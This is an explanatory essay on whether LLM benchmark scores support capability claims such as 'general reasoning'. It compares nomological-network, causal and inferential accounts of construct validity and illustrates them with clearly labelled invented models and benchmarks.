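# Nomological networks and the inference from benchmark scores to AI capabilities

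## Benchmark scores, capabilities and nomological networks

A nomological network is a set of stated relations that links a property nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability, to other such properties and to observable results. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed these networks as a basis for interpreting psychological tests, and some researchers now apply the idea to large language models (LLMs). Developers test LLMs on narrow sets of questions and then describe the models in terms used for human ability. OpenAI has claimed "human-level performance" on graduate exams for GPT-4, and Anthropic has claimed "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" for Claude. *Validating Claims About AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a brief for policymakers, opens with both claims and asks how anyone could verify them.

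A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring answers to them. An item is a single question or task. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of a number sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with the next number missing. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0, any other answer as an error of 1, and the average over all items is the test score. (Most benchmarks report the share of correct answers instead, which is the same information turned round.)

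*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the thing the benchmark's makers want to know about. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can read the problems and rerun the scoring, but the reasoning has to be inferred.

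### Three claims from one number

An invented case makes the inference easier to see. A model, M, takes a benchmark, R1, which consists of 400 logic puzzles with four answer options each. M picks the right option on 340 of them, a score of 85%, and its developer announces that M has strong general reasoning. Neither M nor R1 exists. Between the score and the announcement lie three claims:

- M scored 85% on R1.
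- M is good at logic puzzles.
- M has strong general reasoning.

The statement that M scored 85% on R1 describes an event, and anyone with M's answers and the answer key can check it by counting. It implies nothing about other puzzles. It does not even imply that M would get 340 right if it took R1 again tomorrow, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

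The claim that M is good at logic puzzles extends to puzzles outside R1. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If R1's puzzles were a random sample from such a universe, ordinary statistics would be enough to infer M's generalized accuracy from its benchmark accuracy. The simple method NIST describes calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. For M that gives √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval from roughly 81.5% to 88.5%.

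Both "random draw" and "similar" are problematic. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items exclusively from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. M's interval applies only to puzzles like R1's, which come with answer options, but someone who hears that M is good at logic puzzles will probably expect it to solve one without options.

The claim of strong general reasoning also covers tasks other than logic puzzles, such as planning a delivery route or finding the flaw in a legal argument. A sample of logic puzzles includes none of these tasks. Using 40,000 puzzles instead of 400 would shrink M's interval to about a third of a point either side, but it would not better justify generalising from puzzles to other tasks. Readers tend to make that generalisation without noticing. Freiesleben points out that people interpret a word like "reasoning"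 as they would for another person, so they generalise broadly about behaviour and assume that related abilities come with it.

Real benchmark scores can be overinterpreted in the same way. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. It is a fairly short step to conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because Olympiad problems often draw on similar techniques. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much longer step, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking, and Olympiad results reveal little about these. A talk on the same work, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, begins with GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. From the same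 high GPQA score, a developer may want to conclude that the model has graduate-level reasoning, one user that it can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework.

Salaudeen and colleagues sensibly conclude that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. So a benchmark that measures reasoning poorly can still support a narrower claim, and it would be a mistake to dismiss R1 because its developer oversold it.

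### Capabilities as constructs

Psychologists call a property like reasoning a construct, meaning that researchers infer it from measurements rather than observe it directly. A capability is a construct that describes what a model can do across a range of tasks, including tasks not in the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

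The "if" separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on an occasion). M might solve a puzzle but lose the point because the scoring program cannot read the format of its answer, so a low score does not prove that M lacks the capability. Evaluators also cannot tell from a high score alone which capability produced it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes a related distinction between performance-oriented evaluation, which measures only how well a system did on a test, and capability-oriented evaluation, which looks for the latent factors that cause differences in test results. Evaluators have to infer those factors from varied performance data, because any one task draws on several of them.

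Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. It is a property of the interpretation, and only loosely of the test. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." With the same items and scores, R1 could have high construct validity as a measure of skill at logic puzzles and very little as a measure of general reasoning.

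Current benchmarks often lack evidence of this sort. Reasoning was among the most common targets of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, at 18.5%. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

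### Why psychologists needed something other than a criterion

Psychologists had faced the problem seventy years earlier. The familiar way to validate a test was to choose a criterion (the outcome the tester wanted to predict), measure it independently in the same people, and compute its correlation with the test scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together. This method works well when the outcome is what the tester cares about. For example, an employer who tests how well applicants manipulate blocks cares only whether the scores predict how they will do at work.

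No single outcome can serve as the standard for a test of a trait like anxiety. Sweating palms, a friend's impression of tenseness and a psychiatrist's diagnosis are all related to anxiety, but none of them is anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that shows patients a figure made of dots and treats counting the dots as a sign of "compulsive rigidity". The test is checked against psychiatrists' ratings. When a psychiatrist is asked why he rated one easy-going patient as rigid, he recalls that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as that. The ratings therefore need validating as much as the test does, and the search for another criterion to validate them against would never end.

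Their alternative was to look at a pattern of results. In a hypothetical example, a test, X, correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition and that ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore looks at more correlations. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how far painful electric shocks impair intellectual work, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single correlation would settle what X measures, and even the highest leaves more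 than half of the variation in scores unshared. Confidence that X measures proneness to anxiety depends on how well the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, fits the current theory of anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct such as "anxiety" is useful even when the separate correlations are known, because people who use tests have to forecast behaviour in new situations, for which nobody has computed a correlation. A buyer of M is in the same position, since most of the work the buyer has in mind will not be on any benchmark.

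Measurement doesn't require a perfect criterion either. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometers agreed with touch well enough for people to place some trust in them, and then proved more consistent, giving steady melting points and nearly linear relations with gas pressure. By the time kinetic theory explained why they worked, touch, the original criterion, had become a minor and fallible indicator.

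### Laws that link constructs and observations

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume test performance reflects. Its meaning lies in statements that people with this attribute will, in a given situation, act in a given way with a given probability. The nomological network is the interlocking system of such statements, or "laws", which may be statistical. Some laws relate observables to each other, as when sweating under threat of failing psychology correlates with sweating under threat of failing mathematics. Others relate a construct to observables, such as a law that anxious people score high on test X. Still others relate constructs to one another, as a theory might hold that anxiety goes with low self-confidence.

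They also require at least some of the laws to involve observables. Otherwise, a theory can be elaborate but untestable. Someone might assert that M's general reasoning rests on abstraction, that abstraction rests on deep understanding, and that deep understanding makes general reasoning possible. No test result could count against these claims, because they relate the constructs only to one another. A construct can still be far removed from observation, as long as a chain of explicit, public inferences connects it to a prediction. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that satisfies the second may convince the first that the test has failed.

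They also did not expect the result to be a verdict of "valid" or a single coefficient, since the data often permit only bounds. If a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, then at least .40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then .60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the variation that creativity accounts for. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation.

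Researchers still dispute whether a network is the right foundation for validity, but a very small one can show how the parts work. This invented example has two constructs, general reasoning and factual recall, and two tests of each. The reasoning tests are R1, a set of four-option logic puzzles, and R2, a set of planning problems with short written answers. The recall tests are K1, a set of factual questions with four options, and K2, a set of factual questions with short written answers.

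| Statement | What it links | Can anyone check it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Models with more general reasoning score higher on R1 and R2 | Construct to observables | No |
| Models with more factual recall score higher on K1 and K2 | Construct to observables | No |
| Across models, general reasoning and factual recall are only weakly related | Construct to construct | No |
| Across models, R1 scores correlate strongly with R2 scores, and K1 scores with K2 scores | Observable to observable | Yes |
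| Any reasoning test correlates less with any recall test than with the other reasoning test | Observable to observable | Yes |

The checkable statements follow from the uncheckable ones once someone assigns a strength to each link. Suppose each test correlates 0.8 with its construct, the two constructs correlate 0.3, and nothing else connects the tests. The predicted correlation between two tests is then the product of the links on the path between them, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for R1 and R2, and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.19, for R1 and K1. An evaluator can run a few dozen models on all four tests and compare the observed correlations with the predicted ones. If R1 and K1 correlated at 0.6, some part of the network would be wrong, although the evaluator could not tell which part from that figure alone.

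Each construct also needs at least two tests if nobody can state the strengths of the links beforehand. One test of each construct gives a single observed correlation and three unknown strengths, so almost any result fits. Two tests of each give six correlations and five unknown strengths, which leaves one condition that the data can violate: the R1–K1 correlation times the R2–K2 correlation must equal the R1–K2 correlation times the R2–K1 correlation.

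Agreement between different tests of the same construct, such as R1 and R2, is convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs, such as R1 and K2, than between tests of the same one. A criterion, in the context of benchmarks, is an outcome outside the benchmark that the capability should predict, for instance how many contradictions M finds in a stack of real contracts. (Salaudeen and colleagues use the word more widely, for anything directly measurable.)

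M's 85% does not provide this evidence, because it is one model's result on one test and many such results are needed. But if results from other models already support the network, M's score is a reason to expect that M will do well on R2, which it has not yet taken. Anyone can check this prediction by running M on R2.

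## Choosing an account of what makes a capability claim valid

Suppose an evaluator runs a few dozen models on the four invented tests and finds the pattern of correlations that the network predicts. Psychologists would still disagree about whether R1 measures general reasoning. Followers of Cronbach and Meehl would count the pattern as evidence that it does, though they would want a larger network. Others would object that correlations cannot show that the models have general reasoning, or that it produced the scores. Still others would want to know what the evaluator hopes to conclude about M and how the conclusion will be used.

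An evaluator needs an account of validity before testing anything, because the account determines which results count as evidence. Besides the nomological account, psychology offers a causal one and an inferential one. Their defenders disagree partly because they start from different questions. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) separate what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone can know that it is, how to investigate it, and when to use the scores. They complain that writers on validity had neglected the first question in favour of the others.

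### Attributes that cause scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in the attribute causes variation in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes mercury expand.

Suppose a second invented model, N, scores 70% on R1, 15 points below M. R1 is a valid measure of general reasoning if M and N really have general reasoning, in different amounts, and if differences in the amount produce differences in score like this one. If M leads instead because its developer trained it on some of R1's puzzles, R1 fails to measure any difference in reasoning between M and N, however well it correlates with R2 across other models.

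R1 could therefore be valid even if nobody has checked, or invalid even if every correlation came out as predicted. This account also makes validity a property of the test, whereas Cronbach and Meehl treated it as a property of how scores are interpreted. Borsboom and colleagues say that they emphasize ontology, reference and causality, while other theorists stress epistemology, meaning and correlation. "Reference" here means that the word "reasoning" names something real in the test-taker, though researchers' theories about it may be wrong.

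The two conditions don't specify how much of the variation in scores the attribute must produce. If general reasoning accounted for 5% of the variation in R1 scores and familiarity with multiple-choice tests accounted for the rest, both conditions would hold on a literal reading, but R1 would still be a poor measure of reasoning. Anyone who adopts this definition therefore needs to judge separately how good a valid test is.

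Machine learning researchers also use "causal" in another sense. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines a "causal capability" as the probability that a model succeeds at a task after experimenters intervene on the task's prerequisites. The experimenters give the model correct answers to the earlier steps, corrupted answers, or no answers, and compare the success rates. This can show that a model fails at a task only because it got an earlier step wrong, but it doesn't establish that some attribute of the model produces its scores across tasks, which the causal account of validity requires.

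### Arguments that lead from scores to conclusions

The psychologist Samuel Messick set out the inferential account in 1989, and Michael Kane refined it, notably in 2013. On this account, people validate an interpretation or a use of scores. They state the assumptions that would lead from the scores to the conclusion, then check them. Whether M has an inner attribute of reasoning matters only if the conclusion depends on it.

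Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's version to machine learning. Their scheme is that a measurement and a set of assumptions must together imply the inference:

measurement ∧ assumptions → inference

A researcher defines the intended inference, states the conditions under which it would be valid, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. This usually takes several rounds because the researcher's first claim is too broad.

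They also split long inferences into standard pieces, each with its own conditions. Generalisation goes from benchmark accuracy to generalized accuracy, and needs a large enough random sample of items that are independent of M. Extrapolation extends the inference to other puzzle benchmarks, and needs evidence that performance holds up when the items or the metric change. Conceptualisation goes from a set of benchmarks to the task of solving logic puzzles, and rests mostly on argument about whether the items and the scoring capture what the task involves. A decision, such as buying M, also requires that the decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and has no bad effects on the wider system. Kane compares such steps to the spans of a bridge, so excellent evidence for generalisation will not help a buyer if extrapolation fails.

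Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the method to ImageNet, a fairly narrow benchmark, to see whether progress on it meant progress on image classification in general. ImageNet's challenge asked models to assign images to 1,000 classes, and reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Further datasets also showed large drops in absolute scores and stable rankings. The scoring had problems too. About 20% of the images had more than one plausible label, and a model got full credit if any of its five guesses matched the official one, so "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" counted as a correct answer for a picture of a schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about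 which models are better, but not about absolute error rates elsewhere.

Their other case starts from low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, using data with 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. These low scores may reflect limits in the data rather than inherent unpredictability in life outcomes. There may have been too few families for the models to learn from so many variables, and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had never recorded, such as one child's strong social network outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data typically available will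 probably be poor.

Neither case required a theory of what goes on inside a model, because the researchers cared about performance on a task they could describe fairly well. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that a claim about a capability such as reasoning must meet two further conditions. There must be a theory that explains the construct and its relations to other constructs, and the test data must represent the observable behaviour that the theory links to the construct.

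### The argument for networks

In March 2026 Freiesleben went further and argued that language-model benchmarks need nomological networks in particular. His argument works by elimination, and it is easier to assess with the premises laid out:

1. Developers describe language models with words such as "reasoning", and people who hear these words expect the related abilities that a human reasoner would have.
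2. Benchmark scores can justify such a description only if someone has explained what the word means and how the scores bear on it.
3. The causal account is no use for this at present, because nobody has shown that language models possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning.
4. The inferential account is little use either, because it helps researchers to justify conclusions from scores but not to work out what the construct is.
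5. The nomological account fills the gap. The construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to tests, and nobody has to assume that it corresponds to a part of the model.
6. No other account is available that would do the job.

It follows that researchers who attribute such capabilities to language models should use nomological networks.

Freiesleben considers three replies to his case against the causal account. The first is that researchers who study models' internal workings will find the missing attributes. He answers that their results so far mostly concern narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that reasoning is much further off. The second is to accept that models have no capabilities in the causal sense and stop using the word for them. He finds this too restrictive, because capability terms help people describe and predict what models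 do, whether or not the terms name a real attribute. The third is to weaken the account by identifying the capability with the behaviour itself. The account is then no longer causal, because doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another, and what remains is close to a nomological network.

Freiesleben's argument is persuasive about what evaluators can establish today, but less persuasive against the causal account as a definition. Borsboom and colleagues proposed conditions for a test to be valid, and those conditions could be right even if there is little evidence that they hold. The lack of evidence might only mean that nobody yet knows whether R1 is valid. Freiesleben also objects that it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and this objection to the definition deserves an answer. But most of his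 argument concerns how useful it is to talk about capabilities, which can be useful even if no test is valid in Borsboom's sense.

The premise about the inferential account better supports giving that account and nomological networks different roles than ruling one of them out. Freiesleben points out that Kane thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network. If so, a network is one of the assumptions in an inferential argument, and evaluators need not choose between the two. In the version of *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the journal accepted in August 2026, Freiesleben and Zezulka list nomological networks, theories of how a test-taker arrives at answers, and structural causal models (systems of equations that state what causes what) as different ways to theorise about a construct. They do not require a network, but the theory must still relate the construct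 to others.

The title's claim that benchmarks require networks also depends on an unstated premise that no other account is available. In the abstract, Freiesleben claims only that the nomological account is the most suitable of three. To justify "require", he would have to rule out every other account, including definitions of capability that philosophers and engineers have proposed without any network.

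The argument shows only that if part of what people mean by "reasoning" is that it goes with certain other abilities, then someone who claims that M reasons has to state those relations and check them. "M has strong general reasoning" is a claim of this sort, but "M is good at logic puzzles" barely is, if at all, so the argument gives no reason to demand a nomological network for it.

### Whether a claim defined by a network can be false

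If the network defines the construct, a developer might seem able to avoid any bad result by changing the definition. Suppose R1 and K1 turn out to correlate at 0.6 when the network predicted 0.19. The developer of M keeps all the links between tests and constructs at 0.8 and changes only the link between general reasoning and factual recall. Since 0.8 × link × 0.8 must now equal 0.6, that link rises from 0.3 to about 0.94. If the other correlations between reasoning and recall tests are also near 0.6, the revised network fits the data very well, and the developer still claims that M has strong general reasoning.

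But the sentence no longer means the same thing. In the revised network, general reasoning is almost indistinguishable from factual recall, so the announcement now means little more than that M knows a lot. Freiesleben accepts that revising the network changes the meaning of the construct, and that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. The original claim was false, or at least the data counted heavily against it, and the developer has replaced it with another. So claims defined by a network can be false as long as people can tell which network a claim belongs to. If nobody wrote the network down beforehand, people can't see that the claim has been replaced.

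A version of the worry remains even for honest researchers. Suppose two evaluators agree about everything except whether reasoning is related to processing speed. If the whole network fixes the meaning of "reasoning", they are talking about two different constructs and don't disagree, although we would normally say that they do and that at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, an evaluator who corrects one link after an experiment has apparently switched to a new construct instead of learning something about the old one. The causal account has an advantage here. People who used mercury thermometers before kinetic theory were measuring temperature, the same property that physicists measure now, even though their theory of it was incomplete.

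The nomological account probably still works if only a few central links define the construct and the others are treated as hypotheses about it. For example, an evaluator might stipulate that general reasoning must help with both puzzles and planning, then use data to find out how it relates to factual recall. But the evaluator has to decide which links are central, because correlations don't determine that.

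Borsboom and colleagues also doubt that networks single out constructs. In a passage that Freiesleben quotes, they write that few if any theoretical terms in psychology can be identified unambiguously by their place in a network. In the invented network, general reasoning and factual recall each have two tests linked to them at 0.8, and the two constructs are linked to each other at 0.3. With the names removed, nobody could tell from the numbers which construct was which, because only the content of the tests, puzzles for reasoning and factual questions for recall, separates them.

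Freiesleben replies that psychologists had thin networks because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas it is easy to run the same language model on another benchmark. More tests would break the symmetry if, say, a test of working memory correlated with R1 and R2 but not with K1 and K2, but ten more puzzle sets would not break it. Easy benchmarking therefore helps only if someone has a theory about which further relations would distinguish the constructs.

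### Several networks for the same correlations

Even where a network fits, others may fit equally well. The predicted correlations came from a network in which general reasoning and factual recall are distinct but related. A rival network has three unrelated constructs: a general ability that affects all four tests, a skill that affects only R1 and R2, and a store of knowledge that affects only K1 and K2. Let the general ability correlate 0.44 with every test, and let the two narrower constructs correlate 0.67 with their own tests. The rival then gives these values:

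- R1 with R2: 0.44² + 0.67² ≈ 0.64
- K1 with K2: 0.44² + 0.67² ≈ 0.64
- R1 or R2 with K1 or K2: 0.44² ≈ 0.19

The original network predicted the same figures. With unrounded links, the two networks' predictions match exactly, so testing a thousand more models would not distinguish between them.

In the original network, the construct called general reasoning accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in R1 scores. In the rival, the only general construct accounts for about 19%, and about 45% comes from a skill that may not extend beyond puzzles and planning. M's developer could reasonably describe what R1 measures as "strong general reasoning" if the original network is right, but that would be an exaggeration if the rival is right.

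The direction of influence is just as uncertain. More factual knowledge might improve a model's reasoning, better reasoning might help it infer facts, or larger models might be better at both. Any of these could produce the link of 0.3. A developer who plans to improve M's reasoning by training it on more facts needs to know which explanation is right, although predicting K1 scores from R1 scores doesn't require this.

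### Why correlations are not enough

This brings back the main objection from the causal side. Borsboom and colleagues write that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", a line that Freiesleben also quotes. For example, among models released over several years, scores on R1 and R2 would probably rise with release date. Release date might then correlate with R2 as strongly as R1 does and fit into a network of reasoning tests, but nobody would say that it measures reasoning. A developer could hold a finished model back for a year, which would change its release date but not its reasoning.

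Freiesleben replies that if models do have causal structures that correspond to capabilities, those structures will produce systematic correlations, so agreement between the network and the data is at least a necessary condition for the network to be right. If models have no such structures, he argues, the agreement still partly justifies describing them in the vocabulary of human psychology.

He concedes that coherence (the agreement between network and data) does not suffice for the causal claim. Coherence is also necessary only with qualifications, because a predicted correlation can be missing even when the causal claim is true. If all the models in a study had nearly the same reasoning ability, R1 and R2 would hardly correlate, although reasoning might have produced every correct answer on both. Opposing effects can also hide a cause. If better reasoners wrote longer answers and R2's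 scoring program cut long answers off, reasoning would raise R2 scores in one way and lower them in another, and the correlation could vanish. So when a predicted correlation fails to appear, an evaluator should check that the models varied enough and that nothing masked the effect before rejecting the network.

The other half of the reply is more open to challenge, because whether correlations are enough depends on what they are meant to justify. They may well suffice for summing up how existing models behave. But a buyer of M wants to forecast how a new model will do on new work, and correlations among older models support that forecast only if M's scores arose in the same way as theirs. Suppose M is the first model trained on a million artificial logic puzzles. Its R1 score might rise by 20 points without any change in its planning, and the old correlation between R1 and R2 would then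 mislead the buyer badly. A buyer who knew what produces the scores would have known in advance not to rely on that correlation. Borsboom's objection is strongest when developers have changed how they build models since the evaluators collected their data.

### A capability without a network

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from ordinary talk about what people and things can do. Their recurring example is Kevin, who says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he judged one vase correctly, that would prove little, since he could have guessed. Even if he judged many correctly, he might lack the ability, because he might have memorised those particular vases or be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. He could also have the ability and still fail, for instance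 if the room is badly lit.

Their analysis deals with both kinds of error. A model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing that task. They call being directed at a task "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions.

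An evaluator can test whether a model is trying by changing the input. The output should change if the alteration is relevant to the task and stay the same if it isn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to always output 57 will also get 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change.

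An evaluator who applies Harding and Sharadin's protocol generates many queries, runs them under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test of trying, and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose M's answers pass this test on 300 of R1's 400 puzzles, because they change when a decisive clue changes but not when the characters are renamed. M solves 285 of these 300, or 95%. Since M scored 85% overall, it also picked the right option on 55 of the other 100 puzzles. Guessing among four options would yield about 25, so memory or some shortcut probably helped. The protocol raises M's success rate from 85% to 95%, but on a smaller range of puzzles, and Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

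They acknowledge further limits. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes for the other half of the test. A behavioural test also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same behaviour, and researchers may have to examine the model's internal states to determine what best explains an output.

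This definition doesn't mention working memory, factual recall or any other capability, which seems to show that a network is unnecessary for adding integers or solving puzzles like R1's. But before the protocol can start, the evaluator has to decide which queries count as occasions for exercising the ability and what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin say explicitly that this choice needs construct validity, and they count convergent and discriminant evidence among the reasons to trust it. The choice is nearly trivial for addition, but it's most of the problem for general reasoning, so the evaluator still needs a network, or something that serves the same purpose, to make it.

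Engineers have also recently defined capabilities without networks. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. For M the natural baseline is the 25% expected from guessing, so 85% would be well above it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test samples that share similar conditions, and warns against inferring one from a benchmark's name or a single failed item. These definitions suit a developer who wants to transfer or repair a particular behaviour. But they don't specify what else should be true of a model that "reasons", and a model that had memorised the puzzles might still pass a test of small rewordings.

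### Matching the account to the claim

How much of this an evaluator needs depends on what the developer has claimed. The table lists some possible claims about M, with the most suitable account and the relevant evidence for each.

| Claim | Most suitable account | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| M would score about 85% on new puzzles like R1's | Inferential | Results on fresh puzzles from the same source |
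| M can solve such puzzles | Harding and Sharadin's analysis | Answers that respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones |
| M is better than N at logic puzzles | Inferential | The same ranking on other puzzle benchmarks |
| M has strong general reasoning | Nomological, within an inferential argument | Predicted relations among different tests |
| M scored higher than N because it reasons better | Causal | Experiments that change the suspected cause |
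| A law firm should use M to check contracts | Inferential | Error rates on contracts, and what the errors cost |

The inferential account works well as the overall structure because it requires the evaluator to state the conclusion and the steps towards it. A network can then supply the theory for any step that involves a broad construct, as it does in Salaudeen and colleagues' framework. Harding and Sharadin's test is useful before anyone computes a correlation. If a quarter of M's answers on R1 come from something other than solving the puzzles, and the same is true of other models, some of the correlation between R1 and R2 may reflect shared shortcuts. Causal experiments matter most when two networks fit the same data and the difference between the networks affects what someone will do.

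Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise treat the causal and inferential accounts as complementary: the causal account describes what validity consists in, and the inferential account how to argue for it. They have a point, but the accounts still disagree on one point. Suppose every relation in a rich network held up, and researchers then found that the models contained nothing corresponding to general reasoning, only thousands of separate tricks that training tends to produce together. Freiesleben would still allow evaluators to say that M reasons well, relative to that network. Borsboom and colleagues would have to say that R1 had never measured reasoning, because no such attribute existed. Either way, a buyer could keep using the scores until a new training method produced some of the tricks without the others.

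## Specifying the claim and its network before testing

Freiesleben wants researchers to design the network before the benchmark. Recording the network first keeps a developer from later redefining "reasoning" to suit the results, but his own reason comes from psychologists' experience with complex abilities. People who go straight to building a reasoning test tend to fill it with whatever items are available. They risk construct underrepresentation, which is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct it names. The invented benchmark R1 has this fault as a test of general reasoning because it contains only logic puzzles.

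An evaluator can specify a claim by naming the system and the range of tasks the claim covers, listing the component tasks, stating the sign and rough strength of the capability's relations to other capabilities, and saying which results would count against the claim.

### How often benchmark makers define their target

The best evidence on current practice is the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out those that plainly didn't fit, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Each article had one reviewer, who coded it using a fixed set of questions. To measure agreement,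 two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate, so differences of a few points between the review's percentages mean little.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions contested, because the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of validity, and that figure counts evidence of any kind. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the closest the review comes to reporting convergent evidence, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies release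 without peer review, and practice may have improved since 2024.

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to define the phenomenon precisely, state which aspects they leave out, and measure its components separately. If there is no agreed definition, it still helps to say what the phenomenon is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The makers of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, wrote that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues suggest annotating how much of each skill every problem demands. Without these annotations, nobody can tell whether a model that answers wrongly failed to reason or misread the question.

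### Component tasks and the three levels of human ability

To list the components of reasoning, Freiesleben turns to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its main evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few unobserved dimensions that could account for the correlations among many tests. The theory arranges human abilities in three levels, or strata:

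- Stratum I contains narrow abilities, such as inducing a rule from examples. Freiesleben treats this as the level of tasks, for instance continuing a number sequence.
- Stratum II contains broad abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and processing speed.
- Stratum III contains a single general ability, *g*, which represents the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.

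*General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, a recent study of schooling and ability, counts about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Freiesleben treats reasoning as a weighted combination of its tasks, and a reasoning benchmark as a weighted average of task benchmarks. R1 could supply one of the scores in that average.

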